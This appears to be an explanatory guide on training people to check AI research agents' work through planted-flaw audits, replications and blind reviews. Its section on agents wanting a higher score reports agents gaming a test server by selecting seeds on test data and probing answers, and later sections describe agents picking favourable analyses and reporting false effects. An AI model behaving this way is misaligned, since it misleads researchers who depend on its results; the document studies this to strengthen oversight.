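Ines still doesn't know whether the overlap matters. She changes the split to keep each question together, retrains the probe and gets 71%. She writes that the flaw is in the line that splits the data, that the corrected result is below the plan's 90%, and that she is 95% confident.

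Daniel first traces each number in the paper to the logs, and they all match. He confirms that the runs finished and that half of the answers are deceptive, as the paper says. He also checks for leakage by searching for rows that appear in both the training and test sets. He finds none, because the five wordings of each question are all different. He writes that the experiment is sound, with 80% confidence.

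Daniel's checks were sensible, and some would have caught other flaws. His search for duplicates was close to the right one, but he compared rows when he should have compared questions. Pointing this out would be much more useful than telling him "you missed a data leak". If he had written "flawed, because the test set is too small", a grader who checked only the verdict would have marked him correct, and he would not have learned about the leak.

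His next package should contain the same mistake in a different setting, such as several scans of one patient. The organiser could also use a real case. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) examines a published study of gesture recognition for drone rescues. Leakage between the training and test data undermined that study's claim that the system would work for new people. Several AI models flagged the problem, so the study would suit a session without AI assistants.

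### What students did with planted bugs

Pădurean and colleagues studied how students respond to planted bugs in a University of Auckland programming course, where GPT-4o-mini wrote code from students' descriptions. They analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students, with each session covering one student's work on one problem. If the code failed its tests, the student received it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug. If it passed, the same model produced up to five broken versions, and the student received the first one that ran but failed the tests. If none did, which happened in about 7% of first responses, the student received the correct code.

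Most of the planted bugs were tiny. One started a counter at the wrong value, and another made a loop run one step too far. Students could fix a bug by editing the code or by rewriting their description and asking again. When the first code they saw had a planted bug, 68% began by editing it and 31% by writing a new description. For a natural bug, 45% began by editing and 52% by writing a new description. Their next attempt succeeded about 90% of the time with planted bugs, but only 51% with natural ones. Among students who edited the code, the median change was 4 characters for a planted bug and 24 for a natural one.

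Pădurean and colleagues don't conclude from this that planted bugs are inherently easier. The system planted a bug only after the model had written a correct program, so the student's description was already good enough and the code needed only one small repair. A natural bug often meant that the description was wrong or incomplete. Planted bugs therefore gave students practice in repairing code, while natural bugs gave them practice in saying what the code should do.

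The students seem to have accepted the exercise. In a survey afterwards, about half agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and many wrote that they had practised understanding and debugging code. But these answers only show what the students believed they had learned. The study had no untrained group for comparison and did not test debugging skill before and after the exercise. Pădurean and colleagues recommend adding both in future work. The Auckland results show that planted bugs can work in a large class and get students to edit code, but they don't show that the students became better at checking it.

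### Do planted bugs resemble real ones?

The main objection to these audits is that trainees may learn to find only the sort of error that people plant. Software researchers have debated a similar problem for decades. To measure how well a program's tests find bugs, they make small changes to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and count how many of these changes, called mutants, the tests catch. The count is useful only if tests that catch mutants also catch real bugs.

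Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real bugs in five Java programs. For each bug, they checked whether the test that exposed it also caught mutants that the older tests had missed. It did for 73% of the bugs. Better kinds of mutant could have covered about another 10%. The remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants, mostly because the programmer had used a wrong algorithm or included code that should not have been there.

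Later research has mostly supported using mutants. Ahmed and colleagues cite two studies, one at Google and one with a larger collection of Java bugs, that found a strong link between mutants and real faults. But *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a study that concluded mutants may be poor substitutes for real faults when deciding which tests to run first. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) gives a fair summary of the current position, which is that mutants are valid substitutes in many settings but may contain too many simple slips in arithmetic or logic and too few faulty algorithms.

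All of this concerns automated tests, which work differently from a person reading a research package. But the gap that Just and colleagues found probably applies to audits too. An organiser can easily change one line of a data split, but would have to rewrite most of the experiment to plant a bad approach to the whole problem.

The evidence is mixed on whether planted bugs are easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other AI models had made when writing the code, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests the real bugs were harder to find because they sat in code that a model had generated to look right, whereas a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

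McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to spot. Andrews (2005) had also found that bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, although machine-made mutants resembled real bugs.

The disagreement may come from how the bugs were chosen. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors to check that an AI critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which selected for subtle bugs. A person had already caught each of their natural bugs, which selected for obvious ones. Mahmud's planted bugs were mechanical changes that nobody had chosen for difficulty. So planted bugs aren't consistently easier or harder than real ones, and an organiser can adjust their difficulty.

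Planted bugs need to be the right kind as well as the right difficulty. The best evidence for this is the OpenAI work, although it comes from training models rather than people. Most of the critics' training data had inserted bugs. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, a critic trained this way caught more natural bugs, which nobody had inserted, and raised fewer false alarms. But it also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. If people learn in a similar way, an audit will make them better at finding the flaws it contains but may make them stop looking for others. This is a strong reason to vary the planted flaws and to include some natural ones.

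### Harvesting natural flaws and retiring leaked items

One way for organisers to collect natural flaws is to give an agent ordinary work and wait for it to make mistakes. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared bugs that an agent inserted on request with bugs it caused by accident while adding a feature to a program. The accidental bugs were more varied, and their mix of types was closer to that of real bugs. They came from changes to an average of 4.2 files, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate bugs. Organisers could similarly ask an agent to add a dataset or a new baseline to a sound experiment, then look for anything it broke.

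Another way to plant a bug is to restore a mistake that was already fixed. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model to create bugs by learning from real bug fixes in reverse. In its better version, 94.0% of the results were usable, and people preferred them for realism more often than bugs from a model simply asked to rewrite code. This method would suit research agents, whose logs sometimes show them finding and correcting an error midway. The organiser can restore the error and run the experiment again, using the log for most of the answer key.

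Organisers can also keep a record of their own mistakes. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) points out that anyone who plants faults must already know which faults to plant. It instead records failures encountered while auditing five safety benchmarks. A research group that kept such a record for a year would have a small supply of flaws that nobody designed.

All three methods take work, and many candidates will be unusable. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and ended with 357 bugs that they could reproduce and separate from other changes. The usable share may be even smaller in machine learning. Ahmed and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 3% of the deep-learning faults reported on two popular programming sites were reproducible. The answer key for a natural flaw is also less certain, because the package may contain other flaws that nobody has found.

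Most groups, then, will have to practise mainly on planted flaws and hold back natural ones to test whether the skill carries over. Organisers who have only a few natural flaws can use them to decide which planted ones to keep. *RXSynth* (2026) cites evidence that a model can learn more from artificial bugs selected for their similarity to real ones than from a larger unselected set.

Even a good item eventually stops being useful, and some give away their answers from the start. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) checked 199 tasks in which an AI system had to work out which files in a program needed changing. In 63 of them, the description contained the name or path of one of those files. An organiser can catch such leaks by searching the package for the words in the answer key.

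Other items leak later, when trainees discuss them or when someone posts the package online and it ends up in an AI model's training data. A trainee who opens the right script in the first minute and can't say why has probably heard about the flaw. An AI assistant that names the exact line after seeing only the paper was probably trained on the package. The organiser should then retire the item or build a new package with the same kind of flaw in a different experiment.

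A subtler leak affects the whole set when the planted items share a feature unrelated to the science. McAleese and colleagues looked for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and small models struggled. A simpler test is to show a colleague only the file dates, formatting and writing style of each package and ask which ones contain a planted flaw. If the colleague does clearly better than chance, trainees can use the same cues.

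## Repeating an agent's result independently

In a replication, the trainee repeats part of an agent's work and checks whether the result is the same. Nobody has to plant a flaw, so almost any agent's paper will do, and the trainee practices running experiments as well as reading about them. But the feedback is harder to interpret than in an audit, because when the results differ, the mistake may be the trainee's.

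### Four levels of repetition

The quickest check is to rerun the agent's code. A trainee can also recalculate the results from the agent's saved outputs, such as a model's answer to each test question. A harder option is to write new code from the paper. Finally, the trainee can test the claim on data or models that the agent never used.

Researchers use conflicting names for the different ways of repeating a result. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* uses "replicability" only for getting similar results from new data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses it for writing one's own code, with or without new data. A trainee should therefore report exactly what they redid, because "I replicated it" doesn't make clear whether they collected new data, wrote their own code, or both.

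| What the trainee does | Flaws this can expose | Flaws this repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same code | Crashes, missing files, numbers that the code doesn't produce | Data leaks, wrong metrics, hard-coded results, a lucky seed stored in the code |
| Re-analyses the saved outputs | Misattributed numbers, wrong averages, a badly chosen metric | Anything that went wrong before the agent saved the outputs |
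| Writes the code anew from the paper | Bugs in the agent's code, steps missing from the paper, lucky seeds | Mistakes in the design that the paper describes, faults in the data |
| Tests the claim on new data or models | Leaks, quirks of one dataset, conclusions that are too broad | Shortcuts that also work on the new data |

In the invented probe experiment, a leaky data split raised the score from 71% to 94% because the training data included a reworded version of every test question. Rerunning the code or rescoring the saved predictions still gives 94%.

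Writing new code may or may not expose the leak, depending on how the paper describes the split. If the paper describes holding out 20% of the *questions*, the trainee will keep the wordings of each question together and get 71%. A trainee who faithfully follows a description of holding out 20% of the *answers* will repeat the leak. Testing on entirely new questions exposes the problem in both cases.

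Going straight to new data isn't always the best choice for trainees. If the probe did badly on new questions, the original result might be wrong, or the new questions might be harder. Checks that take less work leave fewer possible explanations for a bad result.

### How to do it

Before running anything, the trainee writes down the claim and what would count as agreement, because afterwards it is easy to decide that any result was close enough.

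Whether a repeated result agrees with the original can depend on how agreement is measured. In *Eleven years of student replication projects*, Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) assessed 176 psychology replications in three ways. The first was an overall judgement of whether the original pattern had come back. The second was whether the new result fell inside the original's prediction interval, the range where a repeat should usually land if only chance separates the two. The third was a p-value for the hypothesis that both results came from the same distribution. The overall judgement correlated moderately with the other two measures (0.36 and 0.27), so the measures sometimes disagreed.

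If the original result was very uncertain, a repeat that finds no effect can still fall inside the interval. If the original effect was large and precisely measured, a repeat that finds a smaller but clear effect can fall outside it. The trainee therefore needs one criterion for whether the number was reproduced and another for whether the conclusion holds. For the probe, these might be "within 3 points of 94%" and "above the 90% that the plan required".

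The allowed gap between the agent's result and the trainee's should depend on how much results vary by chance. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the agent and the trainee each average five runs. The difference between their averages then has a standard deviation of √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.63 points. If the averages differ only by chance, the gap will be below about 1.2 points 95% of the time, so chance alone could explain a gap of 1 point.

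Next, the trainee builds the experiment without reading the agent's code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) followed this rule when trying to reproduce the results of 255 papers, so that differences between a paper and its code would not bias the attempt. A trainee who reads the code first will probably copy its choices, including the bad ones.

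Repeating a result independently is difficult because papers leave things out. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how to make research easier to verify, the success rate in Raff's project rose to 85% when the original authors helped. In an exercise, the organiser can play the author and use the logs to answer the trainee's questions. The trainee should list these questions and every guess they had to make, since each one marks a gap in the paper that could explain a different result.

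The trainee compares results and opens the agent's code only after getting their own result. If the results differ, they can look for the cause by swapping one part at a time between the two programs. For example, if the trainee's probe scores 71% with their own data split and 94% with the agent's, the split is responsible for the gap. They still have to work out which split is right.

A report that a result didn't replicate is incomplete without an explanation of why. Boyce and colleagues could not tell why many, perhaps most, of their failed replications had failed. Psychologists can't rerun a study with the original participants under the original conditions. Someone checking an agent's experiment usually has the code, data and logs, so they have a much better chance of finding the cause.

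### The best of ten seeds

Suppose a new training method has no effect on accuracy, but the measured gain varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. An agent tries ten seeds and reports the best result, a gain of 1.5 points.

If a useless method is run with ten seeds and its gains follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the largest gain will average 1.54 points. An agent that reports only its best seed will therefore report a gain of about +1.5 even though the method doesn't help. If that seed is stored in the agent's code, rerunning the code will give +1.5 every time.

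If the method is useless, its average gain over ten fresh seeds will be about 0, with a standard error of 1/√10, or roughly 0.3 points. A true gain of 1.5 points would be almost five standard errors from 0. A single fresh seed would be far less informative. It would show a gain of 1.5 points or more about 7% of the time if the method were useless, and no gain about 7% of the time if the method really added 1.5 points.

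If the ten seeds show an average gain of 0.2 points, the trainee can rule out a gain of 1.5 points but not one of half a point.

The trainee also doesn't know yet that the agent picked its best seed, since a bug in their own program might be cancelling a real gain. They check by running the agent's code on the ten fresh seeds. If it also averages about 0, the original seed was lucky, and the trainee may find the nine omitted runs in the logs. If it still averages 1.5, the two programs differ, and the trainee has to find the difference. Seed selection could hardly account for a reported gain of 6 points, because even the best of a hundred seeds would average only about 2.5.

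### When the agents wanted a higher score

Wen and colleagues found agents selecting seeds this way in the weak-to-strong study, which involved training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents scored 0.97 and human researchers scored 0.23. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

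The agents never received the correct answers for the test data, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a score. In an extreme case, an agent made the test set part of its training procedure. It trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best on the test, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

Agents also extracted answers from the server by changing only one prediction and seeing whether the score went up. On a maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher altogether. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and saw whether they worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten submissions in hundreds of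 hours of work.

Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found cheating. But rerunning a disqualified program would have produced the same high score, so the researchers also needed to test the surviving ideas on other tasks. They moved two of them from the chat task to maths and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. Wen and colleagues traced that failure to the method's reliance on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

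New data can still be too similar to the old. On maths and coding, tricks that exploited patterns in the data also worked on test problems that were harder or came from a different source. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the idea tested as the agents' "most effective method", but the technical account identifies it as a different one, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97, and someone who read only the announcement would attribute a real result to the wrong method.

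A later study by Anthropic had more success with transfer. Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, in small models. Its best methods also worked on benchmarks it had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, though it may have missed others.

### Running the agent again

A checker can correct for an agent's selection of seeds by trying new ones. Correcting for its selection of an analysis is harder, because nobody knows all the analyses it might have picked. *Inference after coding agents* proposes resetting the agent and running it hundreds of times, which would be impractical with a human researcher.

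A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. It assumes the analyst chose the test without looking at the results. Even a mild preference for good results breaks this assumption. Suppose an agent has two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value. Among the cases where it reports the first analysis, the correct p-value is 2p − p², so a test that should give false positives 5% of the time will give them 9.75% of the time.

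Nobody knows a real agent's preferences, so the method estimates them:

1. Run the agent on the full data, and keep its analysis code and p-value.
2. Draw many smaller random samples from the data and run that code on each. Separate the "favourable" samples, where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one, from the rest.
3. Give each sample to a fresh copy of the agent with the original instructions, and record whether it chooses the same analysis.
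4. Compare how often it does so with favourable and unfavourable samples.

Suppose f is the rate for favourable samples and u is the rate for unfavourable ones. If the two rates are equal, the p-value p needs no correction. Otherwise, the corrected value is pf / (pf + (1 − p)u).

In one example, GPT-6-Luna analysed data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of a minimum-wage rise in New Jersey. The agent had instructions to report the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It found that the rise had increased employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. Across 3,000 replays, it chose the same analysis for 12.6% of favourable samples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The formula gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the result no longer clearly passes the usual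 threshold of 0.05.

The correction also worked on simulated data where every effect was zero. The agent reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets, and the corrected test found one in about 5%. However, the corrected test misses more real effects. It detected a simulated effect 49.5% of the time, while a test planned in advance would detect the same effect 79% of the time. Each result also took at least 240 replays.

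The method corrects only for selection. It assumes that the agent's code is right and that the agent describes its analysis accurately, so a bug in the code would remain in every replay.

A class could use a much smaller version. The same study took data from three real economics papers and removed any true effect, in two cases by shuffling who had received the treatment. The agent still reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 runs. A trainee could shuffle a dataset in the same way, run an agent on it five times and count how many runs report a significant effect. This would show the trainee in an afternoon how readily that agent reports effects that aren't there, though it would not correct the original p-value.

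### What students learn from replication

Psychologists have used replication in teaching for years. In *Teaching Replication*, Frank and Saxe (2012) argue that students should repeat recent findings instead of classic ones. Students have a reason to be careful when nobody knows whether a finding will hold up, whereas a student who gets a different answer from the one everybody knows has obviously made a mistake. They also have to study the methods closely, which a beginner might otherwise skip to get to the exciting conclusion.

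The pair base these arguments on their experience teaching such classes at MIT and Stanford. They judged more than half of the projects good enough to count as real replications, but did not measure whether students became better at judging research. They describe the instructors' time as the main burden.

Boyce and colleagues examined 176 replications from the Stanford course, where each student repeats a published study in ten weeks. About 49% succeeded, and the typical effect was less than half its original size. These results are evidence of how well findings hold up when students with small budgets repeat them, but not of what the students learned. The students generally expected their replications to succeed, so a course could record each student's prediction and see whether the predictions improve with practice.

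*ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz, Hung and colleagues, 2020) describes a master's course in machine learning at Delft University of Technology, where groups of two to four students spent eight weeks reproducing part of a paper. The staff chose papers with available data, a clear table or figure to reproduce, and modest computing needs, which are good criteria for an exercise with agents' papers too. Of the 43 students who answered a survey, most reported learning something new about the scientific process, and the answers suggest that they became more critical of published results.

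Students on another course made similar comments in *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021). One used to accept papers easily and planned to "be more critical from now on". But students can become more critical without becoming more accurate, and neither course tested whether they could tell good results from bad ones.

The wider literature doesn't fill this gap. In *Teaching open and reproducible scholarship*, Pownall, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) reviewed 36 studies of teaching about open research practices, including replication. They had hoped to establish the effects of this teaching, but found so few experiments that they could report only associations.

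Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes the closest example with a research agent, a student challenge at the University of Washington. In spring 2026, 25 teams proposed a dataset and a question, and ten projects went ahead. For several weeks, the students tested hypotheses from AutoDiscovery, an Ai2 agent that searches data for surprising patterns.

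Some students replicated the agent's results on new evidence. One group was designing proteins that switch on under light. AutoDiscovery suggested what the successful designs had in common, and the students found that the pattern held for every design they had tested in the laboratory. When another group gave the agent 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor configurations, about half of its hypotheses were illogical and none was worth pursuing. With measurements from real reactor experiments, it produced about 15 possible leads. A third group learned of a correlation suggesting that routine diagnostic tests might wear out batteries, but only a controlled experiment could show whether they do.

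The students therefore practised deciding what further evidence a claim needed, which few audits require. Ai2 does not report testing what the students learned, and it had an interest in the challenge going well because it made the tool.

### Is it worth the time?

The Delft students each worked about 13 hours a week, or 104 hours over the course. A trainee could do nearly 70 audits of 90 minutes each in that time. Someone would have to build a package with a planted flaw for each audit, which a replication doesn't require. But the audits would show the trainee many more kinds of error, with an answer key for each. In a replication, the trainee may spend weeks getting software to run and learn about only one flaw, or none.

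Replication gives the trainee experience of the choices a paper leaves out and how far each one can move the result. A much smaller task can provide some of this. One option is to remove the parts of the agent's program that split the data and calculate the score, and have the trainee rewrite them from the paper. Another is to have the trainee recreate one figure from a paper with that figure blanked out. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, agents had an hour to do this, and had to design a faithful smaller version if the full experiment was too big. People would probably need an afternoon. No study has compared audits with replications, so the sensible choice, based only on the time they take, is to do mostly audits with an occasional small replication.

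Faraday and other agents can already attempt the figure task, so a trainee could hand the whole job to one of them. The trainee would then have two research packages to check without having practiced checking. Agreement between the packages might also be weak evidence that the result is correct, because two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.

Whatever the rules on AI assistance, the organiser can mark the parts that show the trainee's own thinking, such as the criteria for agreement, the list of guesses and the explanation of any gap. The organiser can also meet the trainee, propose a change to the experiment, and ask them to predict its effect on the result before running it. A trainee who had an agent write some of the code can still do well at this, but one who never looked at the experiment will struggle to explain why the score should fall from 94% to 71%.

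## Blind review of papers written by agents

In a blind review, the trainee gets only the paper and doesn't know whether a person or an agent wrote it. There is no code to run, so the trainee can review several papers in the time one replication takes, but can't check the numbers against the logs. The trainee therefore mainly practices judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion and whether it was worth running.

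### What to hide

Hiding the author removes any prejudice for or against AI. The clearest evidence comes from AI reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the statement of how the authors used AI. Each of the six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement credited AI with all the work. Three gave significantly lower ratings when it described an agent that ran the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. None significantly penalised help with writing or code.

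People may react differently. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that changed only this statement and measured the effect on human reviewers. They cite evidence that people place less trust in those who disclose using AI, but also a study in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts, including AI-written ones, more highly when they knew the source than when they had to guess it.

Hiding the author also has a drawback, because a checker who knows that an agent wrote a paper can look for the mistakes agents tend to make. The organiser can solve this by revealing the author after the trainee gives a verdict, and then letting the trainee revise it.

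Blinding works only if the set also includes papers by people, and even then trainees may guess which are which. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. Other readers do worse. In one of the many such tests reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written texts and 64% of human ones.

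The organiser can delete the statement on AI use and any links to the agent's files, but other clues are harder to remove. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent's paper on personas had 16 references and no data visualisations in its main text, while the human paper on the same question had 52 references and 15 visualisations. After giving their verdict, trainees should guess whether an agent or a human wrote the paper. If they do much better than chance, the review wasn't really blind.

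This kind of blinding is unlikely to improve reviews. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined trials in which medical journals hid authors' names and affiliations. Hiding them changed neither the quality of the reviews nor the rejection rate.

The case for hiding the results at first is stronger. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a trial by Emerson and colleagues. They sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a medical paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version.

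The team planted five errors in each version, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other version. They also scored the positive version's methods section higher, 8.24 against 7.53, though the two sections were identical. A good result seems to have made reviewers less critical, but even reviewers of the other version missed over four-fifths of the errors.

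The same bias, called outcome bias, appears outside science. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* replicates a 1988 experiment on how people judge a medical decision once they know how it turned out. It also cites evidence that basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was too narrow to be informative.

Finally, the organiser can hide other reviewers' verdicts so that the trainee doesn't just follow them. This matters more now that anyone can get an AI review in minutes. The AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested disagreed widely about the same papers. One gave an average rating of 3.95 out of 10 and another gave 8.43, so a trainee who saw an AI review first might form a very different first impression depending on the model. Agreement between AI reviewers isn't especially strong evidence that they're right, since *On the limits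 and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that their criticisms overlap far more than human reviewers' do.

### How to run a review

The trainee works through each paper in this order:

1. Judge the design. The organiser provides the question and the methods, without the abstract, results or conclusion. The trainee writes down any weaknesses and says what result would count against the claim.
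2. Predict the main result, giving a number and a range.
3. Read the whole paper.
4. State the chance that the main claim holds, as a percentage, and list the paper's problems with the most serious first.
5. Guess whether a person or an agent wrote it.
6. Compare everything with the answer key.

The agent's paper on detecting data drift, which Kirgis and colleagues also studied, illustrates the first two steps well. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make a model less accurate. It claimed that no signal from inside the model would help, but it based this on only six signals that had failed. A trainee who saw only the plan could have written that six failures would rule out only those six signals, and would then be less likely to accept the wider conclusion when they reached it.

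The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. On artificial changes to the data, the alarm scored 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before reading on, a trainee could predict its score on real changes. It scored 0.60, so a trainee who predicted 0.75 would learn that tests on artificial changes can overstate how well an alarm works on real ones.

For the fourth step, the organiser has to turn the paper's main claim into a testable statement. For example, "The method improves accuracy" is too vague, but the organiser could use "Over ten new seeds, the method beats the baseline by at least one point on average". The organiser can then score the stated percentages over many papers.

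Trainees who commit to an early judgement may be reluctant to change it. An organiser can check for this with the design in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024). Half of the trainees review a flawed version of a paper, then receive a corrected version and revise their scores. The other half see only the corrected version. If the early judgements don't affect the revised scores, both groups should give about the same final scores.

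### Where the answer key comes from

When nobody has planted a flaw, the organiser needs another way to find out what is wrong with the paper. Different parts of the review need different evidence.

The best way to check whether the main claim holds is to repeat the experiment with new seeds or new data. This takes the most work, but if someone has already replicated the package, this part of the answer key is done. Comparing the paper with the code and logs can settle whether it matches the work. The code and logs won't help to mark a trainee who saw only the paper, but they can show the trainee what a reader of the paper alone would miss.

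*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is one large source of agent papers. It describes a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers without human help and kept the proposals, code, logs and results. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers, with integrity checks and scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. Each paper received only about two reviews, and two of the reviewers had helped to build the system, so an organiser should treat the reviews as a first draft of the answer key.

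The answer key for an experiment's design and importance has to rest on expert opinion. Experts can make it more reliable by judging one criticism at a time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, judging whether each was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. This took 469 hours, or nearly six hours per paper, so a research group could do it for a handful of papers. Criticisms from AI reviewers are worth including because 26% of the issues in the study came only from AI reviewers. If a trainee raises a new criticism, the experts can rate it and add it to the key.

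A conference's decision to accept or reject a paper makes a poor answer key, because a trainee who disagrees with one committee might have agreed with another. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

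A paper's authors also shouldn't grade the reviews. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* found that authors scored reviews recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than reviews recommending rejection. Whoever ran the agent might have the same bias.

### Experts who had already worked on the question

The most knowledgeable reviewer of an agent's paper is someone who has spent months on the same question. For both projects, Kirgis and colleagues recruited researchers who had answered the same question in an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their findings.

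The data-drift agent had the same budget as the personas agent, six days and $3,000 of model usage. Twelve collaborators made forecasts before the runs, and their median estimate of the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%. The personas paper's 2 out of 6 counted as a reject, and the data-drift paper scored 1, a strong reject. The reviewers were impressed by the literature searches, and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own. Kirgis and colleagues trace the poor results to five failures that occurred in both projects:

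- **Poor judgement about what a good paper needs.** The agents relied heavily on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of finding a better experiment.
- **Reluctance to start again.** The data-drift agent had ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different one.
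- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- **Drift from instructions.** Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

A trainee who sees only the paper could notice the weak data and the excess length. Unspent money and abandoned ideas show up only in the logs, though their effects may be visible in the paper. The reviewer of the personas paper complained that heavy hedging made it hard to tell what the agent had done.

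The published reviews can serve as an answer key. For the personas paper, the key would list the reviewer's objections to the traits, the measure, the training data, the unclear purpose and the writing. The reviewer also wanted another control, a model trained on general instructions, to show that the effects came from the traits and not from training itself.

The agent's own AI reviewer had raised most of the main criticisms, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agent gave all the criticisms similar weight. Trainees should rank the problems they find, because a list of twenty problems that includes all the important ones doesn't show that they can tell which ones matter.

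Two cases are very few. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-drift project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, although that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. But the repeat covered the same question, newer models may fail in other ways, and the reviews weren't blind. For training, a bigger drawback is that both papers were bad, so a trainee who rejected everything would get both right. The organiser also needs some good papers. The human paper on personas is now public and addresses the same question, so it could be included if no trainee has read it.

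### Trials of reviewer training

Medical journals have tested whether training makes reviewers better, and the results are mostly disappointing. In the largest trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned about 600 *BMJ* reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. They sent out three papers four to six months apart, one before the training and two after. Each was a published study with nine major and five minor errors planted in it.

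Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, found that before training, 607 reviewers caught an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. The reviewers most often detected biased randomisation, a faulty way of deciding which patients got which treatment. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

Training helped a little. On the second paper, two to three months after the training, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71. After adjusting for the reviewers' earlier scores and for the number of comparisons, Schroter and colleagues no longer found a significant difference. All three groups found more errors than on the second paper, and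 the gap narrowed because the untrained group's average rose the most.

*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a later Cochrane review of ten randomised trials of reviewer training, interprets these data more favourably. It reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of 9 errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7 (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.20 to 0.90). These figures come from a single trial of 418 reviewers, and they closely match those for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial when the two trained groups are combined. If they come from that trial, the Cochrane review adds no new evidence about finding errors, but it suggests that a gain of about half an error may have lasted. The review rates the certainty of this result as low.

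The *BMJ* trial also used only papers full of serious errors. Trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper (92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group, compared with 76% of the untrained group). Rejection was the right answer, but a course that simply made people harsher would have had the same effect.

Other kinds of training have done no better. According to Cochrane, e-mails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods and results. In one small trial, individual feedback on scoring had little or no effect on how much reviewers agreed with each other.

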